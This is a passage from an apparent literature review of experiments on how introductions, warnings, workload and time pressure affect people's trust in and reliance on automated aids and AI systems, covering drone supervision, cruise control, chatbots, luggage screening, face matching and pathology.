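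Clare assigned the passages at random, so they allow a better test of whether initial trust affects coverage. Praise raised initial trust substantially across 16 people of varying skill, and their coverage was only 1.3 points below the control group's. If starting with more trust were a major cause of poor coverage, that gap should have been larger. Trust may still matter more at lower levels, which criticism failed to produce.

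Operators could improve results by intervening in most missions. In 80 of the 96 missions, they did better than the "obedient human", whose vehicles covered 56.2 per cent of the area, and the best of them reached 85.0 per cent. The experiment did not find a way to get more operators to intervene well by changing what they thought of the scheduler beforehand.

### Other studies of gamers

In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) at the University of Central Florida had 101 people supervise several simulated aircraft for an hour, varying the workload and how much the automation did. Gamers trusted the automation more in demanding conditions, consistent with Clare's finding that they tend to trust it more. They also did better on a demanding surveillance task and reported less distress. Their extra trust may therefore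 have been sensible, since handing work to automation can free a busy operator for other tasks.

A year later, *Automation Reliability and Other Contextual Factors in Multi-UAV Operator Selection* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2016) compared a high-reliability automated aid with a low-reliability one while participants were tired. More experienced gamers relied less on the low-reliability aid, whereas a general tendency to over-trust automation should have made them rely on it more. Together, the two studies suggest that gamers may tell good automation from bad better than other people do, at least when the faults are frequent enough to notice. Clare's scheduler was harder to judge because its plans were usable, and an operator had to look at the whole map to see what the plans left out.

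General Aviation News (2017) reported a study of drone supervision, led by Jacqueline Wheatcroft, in which gamers and professional pilots were the most confident in their decisions. Gamers' confidence tracked their accuracy whether or not the decision was dangerous. All groups were more confident when they left a decision to the drone than when they intervened. Confidence in a decision is different from trust in automation, but people who know when they are likely to be right can better judge when to overrule the automation.

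Some evidence also suggests that gamers have attention to spare. Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues, in *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, found that gamers perceived a lower workload as drone pilots. Clare thought that spare attention might have kept gamers from making mistaken attacks after criticism. But gamers were the operators in five of the 14 missions with such mistakes, about their share of the participants. Five missions are too few to establish whether criticism affected gamers' mistakes differently.

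Clare, Cummings and Repenning suggested priming gamers during training and at regular intervals throughout missions to stop them from over-trusting automation, but the experiment did not test repeated messages about the scheduler. The red line was the only cue participants saw throughout, and setting it high lowered their confidence without improving coverage.

A proper test would require recruiting gamers in advance and randomly assigning each one a passage. It would need roughly 22 to 30 gamers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 6.4 points. It would also need to include a count of mistaken attacks, since a few more points of coverage may not justify even one strike on a friendly vehicle.

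## 2013 to 2026: introductions that raise or lower trust in vehicles and AI systems

At MIT, praise for a scheduler raised operators' trust without changing how much ground their vehicles covered. Researchers elsewhere used the same method with driver-assistance systems and later with AI, changing what people were told about a system but not the system itself. Driving is a useful test because a driver who trusts the automation too much looks away from the road, and experimenters can record where drivers look, how fast they take over and whether they crash.

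### A cruise control with its faults left out

In 2013 Beggiato and Krems published an experiment on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the car in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. The researchers chose 51 people from 396 applicants and split them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description that included the possible failures, another read an idealised description that left them out, and the third read about additional failures that never occurred.

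*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, describes how drivers' trust and attention changed over three simulated drives within six weeks. Every participant drove the same 56 km of motorway each time while also working on a visual task unrelated to driving. Beggiato reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would do less of this task, so he used the rate at which they completed it to measure their situation awareness.

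| What drivers read | Trust over the three drives | Attention where the system might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the other task as such situations arose |
| Failures left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers cut back only after first meeting a failure |
| Failures added that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Awareness had declined by the second drive |

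The first two groups met the same failures, but trust rose in one and fell in the other. Knowing about a fault beforehand evidently kept it from damaging trust. Dzindolet and colleagues had found something similar with their soldier-detecting aid, but there the explanation raised trust even when the aid did not deserve it. Beggiato's correct description also told drivers when to pay attention, and they did so. In Lee and See's terms, it improved the specificity of the drivers' trust. This evidence is about attention and does not show that better-informed drivers would have had fewer accidents.

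Drivers tended to forget failures they had been warned about but never experienced. The same could happen with a real but rare fault. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 km, a driver who covers the 168 km of this experiment has only about a 15 per cent chance of meeting it, so to most drivers the warning would seem as unfounded as the false ones did. Beggiato therefore recommended reminding drivers periodically of a system's limits.

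He also had 15 people read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drive a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving, which is roughly ten times as long as one of the MIT missions. Even if an introduction influences people only while they are still learning about a system, its influence could last through several short missions.

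### Six collisions after a favourable introduction

In 2018, Körber, Baseler and Bengler published the clearest evidence of harm. They put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway but still needed a driver ready to take over. Before the 17-minute drive, some read an introduction meant to promote trust and the others read one meant to lower it. Each drive included three situations in which the driver might take over, which was optional in the first and third but necessary in the second to avoid hitting an obstacle.

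The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-promoted group looked less at the road and more at an unrelated task. In the critical situation, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group, and a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were of equal size, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2 per cent of the time.

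According to the published summary, the trust-promoted group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the automation in the two optional situations, even though more trust should have led to fewer interventions there. Either the summary has the groups reversed or the introductions affected something besides trust.

The experiment had no group with a neutral introduction, so we cannot tell whether the favourable information made drivers careless or the unfavourable information made them unusually careful. Drivers who watch the road all the time also get little of the freedom that such a car is meant to provide, and counting collisions does not measure that loss.

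Trust itself may not have caused the slow reactions. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared how users and non-users of the system responded when it failed. Users' reactions depended on their mental model of the system, or their understanding of what it does and when, but their trust in it had no effect. An introduction can change both trust and the mental model, so random assignment shows only that the introduction as a whole made a difference. The same problem applies to the gamers at MIT, who could simply have acted on the tips in the critical passage.

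### A less accurate aid that operators trusted about as much

US Army researchers tried to change trust by changing the aid itself and largely failed. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, wanted a reliable way to produce high and low trust in later experiments. Twenty-two qualified operators of the Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle drones flew an hour-long simulated mission. Their main job was to find a high-value target in a busy civilian area. An automated system also alerted them to enemy armoured personnel carriers, and they had to look at each location and confirm or deny the sighting. The system was 90 per cent accurate for 11 operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other 11.

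Average trust was almost the same in both groups on two questionnaires, one of them by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Based on earlier experiments, Wilson and colleagues had expected the group averages to differ by about one standard deviation, but the difference was less than a fifth of that. Wilson and colleagues also recorded how operators used the system, but their results cover only what operators said about it.

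The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. Because there were many questions, these two differences may be due to chance.

The pandemic stopped recruitment short of the planned 34 people. With 22, the experiment had about a 60 per cent chance of detecting the expected effect, instead of about 80 per cent. The true effect could therefore be anything from nearly as large as expected to moderate in the opposite direction.

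Operators might also not have noticed the difference because each saw only one of the systems, and in ten alerts the better system would give one false alarm and the worse one three. They had to check every alert anyway, so a false one added little work. If trust ratings can stay almost the same despite a gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy, then flat ratings after a few critical sentences do not prove that readers ignored those sentences.

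Fatigue may have mattered too. The operators took part in the evening, after duty days of more than 12 hours, and the most tired showed by far the largest gap in trust between the two systems. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people become more sensitive to a system's failures. But they divided 22 people into three levels of fatigue and two of accuracy, an average of fewer than four people per group.

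### Expecting help from an AI that does not exist

Some experimenters have described an AI system to people without providing one. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch and colleagues told people online that an AI would study their webcam image and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. This raised people's expectations and, in a second experiment, their opinion of how well they had done. Their error rate did not change significantly in either experiment.

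In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tested whether a bad description would have the opposite effect. They asked people to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, had flashed on a screen. They told participants that an AI would adjust the pace in half of the trials to their stress levels, measured by electrodes on their fingers. In fact the pace was random throughout.

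One group of 31 read that the system was "cutting-edge", "reliable" and "safe", and had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other 33 read that it was new, untested, "unreliable" and "risky", and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. Averaging their predictions before the task and their estimates after it, participants put their scores at 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They did do slightly better when they thought it was on, with 90.1 per cent correct against 89.4 per cent, and they answered 7 milliseconds faster. How the AI was described had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy.

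Kloft and colleagues concluded that people are biased towards expecting AI to help and that negative descriptions do not remove this bias. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. The group that read the negative description rated overall performance about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from a full point lower to slightly higher. Ten of the 64 participants also said afterwards that they had not believed an AI was adjusting the pace, and another 27 had been suspicious.

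Their follow-up experiment suggests the warning may be more useful than it first appeared. They gave the bad description to 90 people online and asked them questions about it. Of these, 46 had to answer every question correctly before continuing, while the other 44 could continue whatever they answered.

| Expected effect of the AI | Could continue without understanding | Had to understand the description |
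|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (4 = no difference, 7 = much better) | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Speed (50 = no difference, 100 = much faster) | 70 | 61 |
| Additional correct answers | 20 | 3 |

Some of the optimism evidently came from people who had not taken in the warning, much like someone who clicks past a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. But even those who could repeat that the system had made people perform worse still expected it to improve their overall performance and speed. Everyone in this experiment read the negative description, so we can't tell how much it lowered their expectations.

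None of this is evidence about reliance. There was no AI, so people had no advice to accept or reject, and expecting to do well could not have led them to follow wrong advice.

### A caring chatbot, a machine or a companion

Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people one of three things about a mental health support chatbot: that it cared about them, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Afterwards, 88 per cent of those told that it cared believed what they had been told, compared with 79 per cent of those told that it had no motives and 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative. People who believed the chatbot cared also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

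Part of that last link may run in the opposite direction, because a pleasant conversation may lead someone to conclude that the chatbot cares. The priming also had a stronger effect with the more sophisticated of the experiment's two chatbots. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of a feedback loop, in which the user and the chatbot reinforced what the user already believed. A person who expects kindness may write more warmly and receive a warmer reply. This complicates such experiments because, while a cruise control works the same way whatever its driver has read about it, two people using the same chatbot can have quite different conversations.

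*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied the language models that underlie such chatbots. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge were assigned to watch one of three videos or none. The videos each lasted under five minutes and had the same introduction, narrator and conclusion. One explained how a model generates text, another described the tasks it suits, and the third presented it as a possible companion with intentions of its own.

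People who watched the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as intentions and memory, but did not trust the models' answers more. Their trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who watched the video about tools, and the other two groups fell in between. Chen and colleagues repeated the survey with 604 new people nine months later and found the same effect on perceived mental capacities.

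A single word may be too weak to change people's judgements. Dorsch and Deroy, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then evaluate three imagined situations involving AI in cars. Using "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" did not significantly affect their judgements. Because both words are favourable, the experiment could not have detected an effect that they share.

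Warmth can also come from the chatbot itself rather than an introduction. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how warm an AI was and how closely it tailored its answers to the user's circumstances. In every condition, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. People who believe a chatbot is caring may therefore rate it as more trustworthy without being any more likely to follow its advice.

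### Is trust easier to raise than to lower?

Several of these results suggest that trust is easier to raise than to lower. At MIT, praise raised operators' trust in the scheduler, and criticism did not significantly lower it. Most people accepted that a chatbot was caring, but fewer than half accepted that it was manipulative. The limits of the rating scale cannot explain the MIT result, because operators who had read nothing rated the scheduler 5.44 out of 7, which left far more room for ratings to fall than to rise.

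People also bring their own expectations, which an introduction has to overcome. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who had not yet seen any of an AI's results expected its accuracy to be about 7 percentage points higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who knew more about AI also expected more of it, so general education about AI will not necessarily make users more sceptical.

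Other results suggest the opposite. In the small tractor experiment by Mayer and colleagues, calling the system a prototype shifted students' expectations twice as much as praising it, compared with the group told about its possible errors. Drivers in Beggiato's study also started with less trust after reading about failures that did not exist.

The content of the criticism may explain part of the difference. Beggiato's drivers read about particular problems with the cruise control. The MIT passage consisted mostly of other users' complaints, which readers could blame on those users. Telling people that a friendly chatbot is manipulative contradicts what they see in the conversation. This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment has yet compared specific criticism with vague criticism and matched each with equally specific praise.

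Trust also changed with experience in Beggiato's simulator. Drivers who had read too many warnings regained trust as they found that the system worked, while those who had read the idealised description lost trust from one drive to the next. On this evidence, exaggerated warnings do less lasting damage to trust than concealed faults. But everyone in the experiment drove with the cruise control and so could see it working. Lee and See's account of trust and reliance implies that a person who reads the same warnings and leaves the system switched off will learn nothing that could restore his trust.

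The AI experiments provide little evidence of how long an introduction's effect lasts, since people gave their answers in the same session as they received the introduction. Some of the effect can wear off even within an hour or so. Kloft's participants expected a clear gain in speed from the AI, rating it 62 on the scale where 50 means no difference, but lowered their rating to 55 after using it.

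### Doubting all advice or only the bad advice

Suppose a warning makes people accept less of an aid's advice. Whether this helps depends on which advice they stop accepting. Let *p* be the share of the aid's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that people accept and *b* the share of wrong answers that they accept. When a question has two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so:

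joint accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Discrimination is the difference between *a* and *b*. For an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, the table compares a warning that makes people doubt every answer with one that makes them doubt only the wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| General warning | 70% | 50% | 66% |
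| Warning that improves discrimination | 90% | 50% | 82% |

Both warnings reduce over-reliance, measured as acceptance of wrong answers, by the same amount. The general one still does more harm than good because it also makes people reject right answers, which are four times as common. To do as much good as harm, a warning about this aid must lower the acceptance rate for wrong answers four times as much as the rate for right ones. A smaller ratio is enough if accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. If an aid is right less than half the time, even a general warning helps.

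An experiment therefore has to report acceptance of good and bad advice separately. Chen and colleagues came closest to this in their second experiment, in which 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half, independently of whether they were right, contained a contradiction, such as stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is completely banned. Participants who had watched the video about machines were less likely to rely on the contradictory answers.

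The reduction depended on a feature of the answer, so it was more than general scepticism. The machine video also did not work by making people think badly of language models, since those who watched it in the first experiment felt more positive about the models than people who had watched nothing.

In this test, though, avoiding contradictory answers would not by itself improve anyone's score. Half of those answers were right, so a person who rejected all of them would lose as many points as he gained. Outside the laboratory, an answer that contradicts itself is probably wrong more often than a consistent one, so rejecting contradictory answers should be useful, although it doesn't protect against answers that are consistent but wrong. In an earlier experiment, from which Chen took the questions, Kim and colleagues found that people notice inconsistency in such answers more readily than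 they notice errors.

Telling people exactly which source is unreliable seems a more direct solution. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft, each of which labelled vehicles on the ground as enemy or friendly. Students could accept the label or look at a photograph for up to two and a half seconds before deciding. All four aircraft were always right for some students, while for the others one was right only 70 per cent of the time. Half the students learned each aircraft's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every decision.

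Students who did not receive the accuracy figures and feedback trusted the poor aircraft and the three perfect ones about equally, and checked their photographs about equally often. Students who did receive them gave the poor aircraft lower trust ratings than the others, but Shaw reports that this better-calibrated trust did not lead to better performance. One reason may be that there was little room to improve, since someone who accepted every label would be right 92.5 per cent of the time if the aircraft reported equally often. Knowing which aircraft to doubt also does not help a student who cannot identify the vehicle in the photograph. Because students received the accuracy figures and the feedback together, we cannot say which improved the ratings.

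An introduction comes before the user has seen any advice, so at most it can describe the kinds of cases in which the system fails. It cannot mark a particular answer as doubtful, as a confidence display can, or make the user stop to think about one, as forced reflection can. Beggiato's correct description described such cases for cruise control, whose failures follow from the limits of its sensors. A language model's errors are harder to describe this way because a wrong answer may look just like a right one.

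*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) proposes that people routinely check a chatbot's answers, however much they trust it, whereas warnings usually combine checking with distrust. Checking a chatbot is easier than checking many older decision aids, since a user can consult another source, ask for a new response or have the chatbot explain its reasoning. The paper also points out that nobody has directly tested whether trust makes people check less in everyday conversations with chatbots.

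If they do not, lowering trust would be a poor way to get more checking. Asking for it directly may not work either. In Skitka's study, putting the word "Verify" on every instruction did not reduce the student participants' errors. How people check also matters. An explanation from the chatbot is the easiest check to get, but explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, whereas an outside source can contradict it.

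## 2008 to 2026: experiments on reliance under time pressure

Checking an aid's advice takes time, and many operators have little to spare. Time pressure can affect people's use of an aid in three ways.

A short deadline leaves less time to check each piece of advice, so people must accept it, reject it or guess. Other duties can also take attention away from the aid, even when no single decision has a deadline, and an operator who seldom looks at the aid's work will miss most of its errors. A short mission also gives people less experience with which to correct a wrong first impression, an effect that trust inertia produces in Clare's model.

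| Effect of time pressure | With a good aid | With a poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to check advice | People who accept it unchecked may do better | People who accept it unchecked do worse |
| Less attention for noticing errors | Little harm, because there are few errors to miss | Many errors go unnoticed |
| Less experience with the aid | Early distrust lasts, and people waste good advice | Early trust lasts, and people follow bad advice |

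The result depends on what the operator believed beforehand only because the operator lacks experience with the aid. That inexperience has more to do with the length of a mission than with its pace. An operator who makes a decision every five seconds sees twice as much advice in ten minutes as one who takes ten seconds, and may learn about the aid faster if he also finds out whether it was right.

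Time pressure usually makes people's own judgement worse too. Suppose a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time without time pressure and 70 per cent with it, and that time pressure raises the share of advice he accepts from 50 to 80 per cent, whether or not the advice is right. By the earlier formula for joint accuracy, time pressure would raise his accuracy with the aid from 87.5 to 90 per cent if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, but lower it from 70 to 62 per cent if the aid is right 60 per cent of the time. On these figures, time pressure improves joint accuracy only if the aid is right more than about 87 per cent of the time.

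### When haste improves the result

In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) and several later papers, Stephen Rice and his colleagues reported that people under severe time pressure depend more on automation. Rice and Keller found in 2009 that such people complied more with a diagnostic aid, according to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*. That paper reports a follow-up experiment with an aid that was 95 per cent reliable. People with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those under time pressure did at least as well as the aid.

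Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied both the aid's reliability and the time allowed. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission, and those under time pressure depended more on the aid. Their greater dependence improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not, as one would expect if haste leads people to accept advice unchecked.

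They suggested that time pressure could stop people from neglecting highly reliable aids. But a designer would have to know in advance that the aid deserved more reliance, and could then tell operators how accurate it was instead of hurrying them. Time pressure also leaves operators less able to catch the aid's errors.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that time pressure did not increase dependence on an automated aid. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives by moving a small viewing window over each image. Some had five seconds per bag and others ten, and everyone worked both with and without an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. Accuracy averaged 83.7 per cent with five seconds and 90.4 per cent with ten. It was slightly lower with the aid (86.3 per cent) than without it (88.3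 per cent), and time pressure did not change this difference.

Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments had put people under much greater time pressure. Their own task was also fairly easy, and the aid was no better than the participants, so even those in a hurry had little reason to defer to it. Someone who followed its every recommendation would have scored 85 per cent, only about one point above the hurried group's average and five points below the other group's.

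Participants had reason to treat the aid's two messages differently. In each block of 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Its "no threat" message was therefore correct for 22 of 23 bags, while its alarm was correct for only 29 of 37. A hurried screener could reasonably spend less time on bags marked as safe, if missing an occasional weapon were acceptable. Participants searched harmless bags less thoroughly when they had the aid.

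### Advice before or after one's own judgement

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Rieger and Manzey on luggage screening, with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, time pressure reduced performance both with and without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only those who had no aid. Time pressure never improved performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

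Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) also studied people who made a decision before seeing an AI's advice. They found that time pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began, according to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023). *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people given more time were more likely to give up their initial decision and accept the AI's recommendation.

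That finding makes sense because changing one's mind also takes time. A hurried person may stay with the first answer, which is the aid's if the advice appears at the start and their own if they have already decided. Time pressure can therefore cause under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

Swaroop and colleagues compared these arrangements directly. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, some saw them afterwards, some had a mixture, and some had no help. In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers. Under time pressure, people over-relied more on advice that came first, and they answered faster with it than with the other arrangements. The researchers did not see this pattern among people without timers.

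In a smaller experiment with 159 people, the timers were on in some five-minute blocks and off in others. Time pressure changed people's behaviour when they first experienced it, but they behaved much the same after the timers were turned off. An experiment that tests each person under both conditions can therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure.

### Haste and people who already over-rely

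In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, a participant's over-reliance on the AI in the first half predicted over-reliance in the second. People who over-relied more were also quicker on average. In the group that received a mixture of arrangements, only those who did not over-rely were more accurate with the AI than both unaided people and the AI alone.

Time pressure may affect over-reliers less than other people because they check less to begin with. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a careful check raises that to 90 per cent. Someone who checks two answers in ten will score 82 per cent, and someone who checks eight will score 88. A deadline that leaves time for only five checks doesn't affect the first person's score but lowers the second's to 85. Over-reliers may have time left over, so Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing them down by showing the advice only after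 they have made their own decision.

This suggestion comes from an exploratory analysis in which Swaroop and colleagues grouped people by how they behaved, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as skill at the puzzles. If someone follows wrong advice because they cannot solve the puzzle, making them decide first would take extra time without much benefit.

### Recognising faces in two seconds

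In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

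| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures before advice follow from the final accuracy and the average of the two that Hua and colleagues report.)

People changed more answers when they had seen the faces for less time, which Hua and colleagues took as greater reliance. But with less time, people also got more first answers wrong, so they had more wrong answers to change. People changed about 48 of every 100 wrong first answers when they saw the faces for two seconds, 49 when they saw them for five and 46 for ten. Time pressure apparently made people disagree with the system more often, but didn't make them much more likely to change their answers when they disagreed.

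Participants in this experiment could not look at the photographs again to check the advice. The time limit weakened their own judgement, and the experiment shows that an accurate aid can make up for most of that loss. It does not show what happens when people have less time to examine the advice itself.

Advice made people less accurate on the pairs that the system got wrong. Accuracy on these fell by 44 per cent of its initial level with two seconds, 45 per cent with five and 31 per cent with ten. The difference between time limits was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect because it had only two such pairs per time limit.

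People's confidence in their own answers did little to protect them from the system's errors, because they were most likely to switch to its answer when they had been guessing, whether it was right or wrong. By a rough calculation from the published counts, when the system contradicted people, they switched about half the time if it was right and about four times in ten if it was wrong. They would have scored 92.3 per cent by accepting every answer the system gave.

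### Pathologists and military officers

Most of these participants were novices, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half the images. The AI was a working program, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on the others.

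The experts did better overall with the AI, which reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

These cases are few, and some may not be automation bias. Seven per cent of 560 assisted estimates is about 39, or roughly 20 with time pressure and 20 without. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in genetic testing. Estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so an expert who said 26 per cent the first time and 24 per cent the second could count as a case of automation bias even if he had ignored the AI.

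A second analysis used the size of each estimate. It treated the expert's final answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

If a pathologist working alone estimates 30 per cent, the AI estimates 50 per cent and the final answer is 40 per cent, *w* is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on this idea and found that the AI's estimate had more influence under time pressure, though still slightly less than the experts' own estimates. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone, which fits Lee and Moray's findings on self-confidence.

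Greater influence may be justified, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better answer than either alone, and an expert's estimate deserves less weight when it is hurried. To establish over-reliance, we would need to know whether experts gave the AI more weight than its accuracy warranted on the images where it was wrong.

Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers four or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. Some decisions involved a conflict between military advantage and harm to civilians. The type of scenario affected how often participants attacked, but Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time pressure or AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility for the decision at 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and at 71 when they had four seconds and 73 when they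 had 15.

They interpret people's lower sense of responsibility under time pressure as support for the idea that haste can lead to over-reliance. But people may have felt less responsible simply because they had no time to think. The frequency of attacks also cannot show over-reliance, because it doesn't show whether people attacked when the AI recommended it and held back when it did not.

### Deadlines, workload and trust in vehicle supervision

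The operator of a scheduler usually has short deadlines and several tasks to do at once. Tatasciore and Loft varied the deadline in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), where participants accepted or rejected advice about which uninhabited vehicle was best for each mission. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, people given 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and detected fewer of its errors than people given 25. This task is more like an operator's decision about a proposed plan than luggage screening is, because the person has to compare several options.

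In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2009) studied how people matched missiles to missions with an automated aid. People called on the automation significantly more after the timing requirements changed near the end of the task, but the study did not detect a change in problem-solving strategy. More calls could mean greater reliance. However, new requirements also give people a reason to recalculate, and someone can ask the aid for a new plan without accepting it.

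Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, varied the workload rather than the deadline. Twenty-eight people directed either four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. In both conditions, a survivor in critical need would die within two minutes. Rescues went significantly worse with eight drones and an area almost twice as large.

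The drones' automation also suggested flight paths, switching between good and poor suggestions every three minutes. Participants could inspect a path, accept one without looking or reject them all, and could update a trust rating at any time. They behaved more trustingly when their ratings were high. But good suggestions could have raised both trust and acceptance, so changing trust alone might not have changed what people did.

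A heavier workload can lower trust in an aid whose reliability hasn't changed. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, had 40 people steer a moving target, manage fuel and respond to engine warnings from a system that was 70 per cent reliable. One group had to steer better than they had during practice, while the other could let their steering get somewhat worse. Harder steering lowered trust in the system's performance only in the second group.

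Sato and colleagues had expected people who concentrated on steering to look at the warning system less and so trust it less, but they found the opposite. Whatever the explanation, the experiment suggests that trust can fall even when the automation has not become less capable and people have not seen more of its errors.

Busy people can trust an aid less and still rely on it more. Daly's participants and Ranes's aviators relied on automation more when they were busier. But in a 2018 experiment by Lin and colleagues, people supervising several aircraft neglected surveillance tasks and tended to use the automation less when they were overloaded.

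The difference may come from how much effort the automation takes to use. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that people with less spare mental capacity decide more intuitively whether to rely on automation. That could make them more likely to accept advice that takes one click, but not advice that they must first open and study.

### A test of initial trust under time pressure

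Clare's operators at MIT worked under time pressure in every mission, and no group did the same work at a gentler pace. The experiment therefore cannot show that time pressure makes initial trust matter more. Operators who had read criticism replied more slowly, but without that comparison it is unclear whether time pressure contributed to the difference.

None of the experiments above varied both initial trust and time pressure. Mayer and colleagues suggested that busy people depend more on an aid's description, but they based this on a comparison of different experiments. Swaroop and colleagues came closer by comparing people who differed in over-reliance, with and without time pressure, but they measured over-reliance instead of changing it.

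A direct test would randomly assign operators to read either praise or criticism of the scheduler and then to work at a fast or slow pace. The slow missions could last 40 minutes instead of 20, with vehicles moving at half speed and the same number of targets, messages and proposed plans. Operators would then have twice as long for each decision without seeing more plans to learn from. If initial trust matters more under time pressure, the performance gap between the praise and criticism groups should be larger in the fast missions.

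The passages should contain no tips about using the scheduler, and the experimenters should check before the missions begin that the passages have changed operators' trust. Each operator should work at only one pace, because habits formed in a hurry can persist. A further group could work at the fast pace for 40 minutes and see twice as many plans. If the effect of the passages faded in the second half, that would suggest experience had corrected the operators' first impressions.

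The experimenters would also need to vary the scheduler's quality, since doubt is useful only when operators can improve the plans. They would need to record separately how often operators accept good and bad plans.

Such a test would need many more people than the 48 at MIT. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 6.4-point difference in coverage would take 22 to 30 gamers per group. Detecting an effect of the passages that was 6.4 points larger under time pressure would therefore take about 44 to 60 people in each of four groups, or 176 to 240 in total for one scheduler. Repeating the test with another scheduler would double that total.

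## 2016 to 2026: how workers accept and override computer-made schedules

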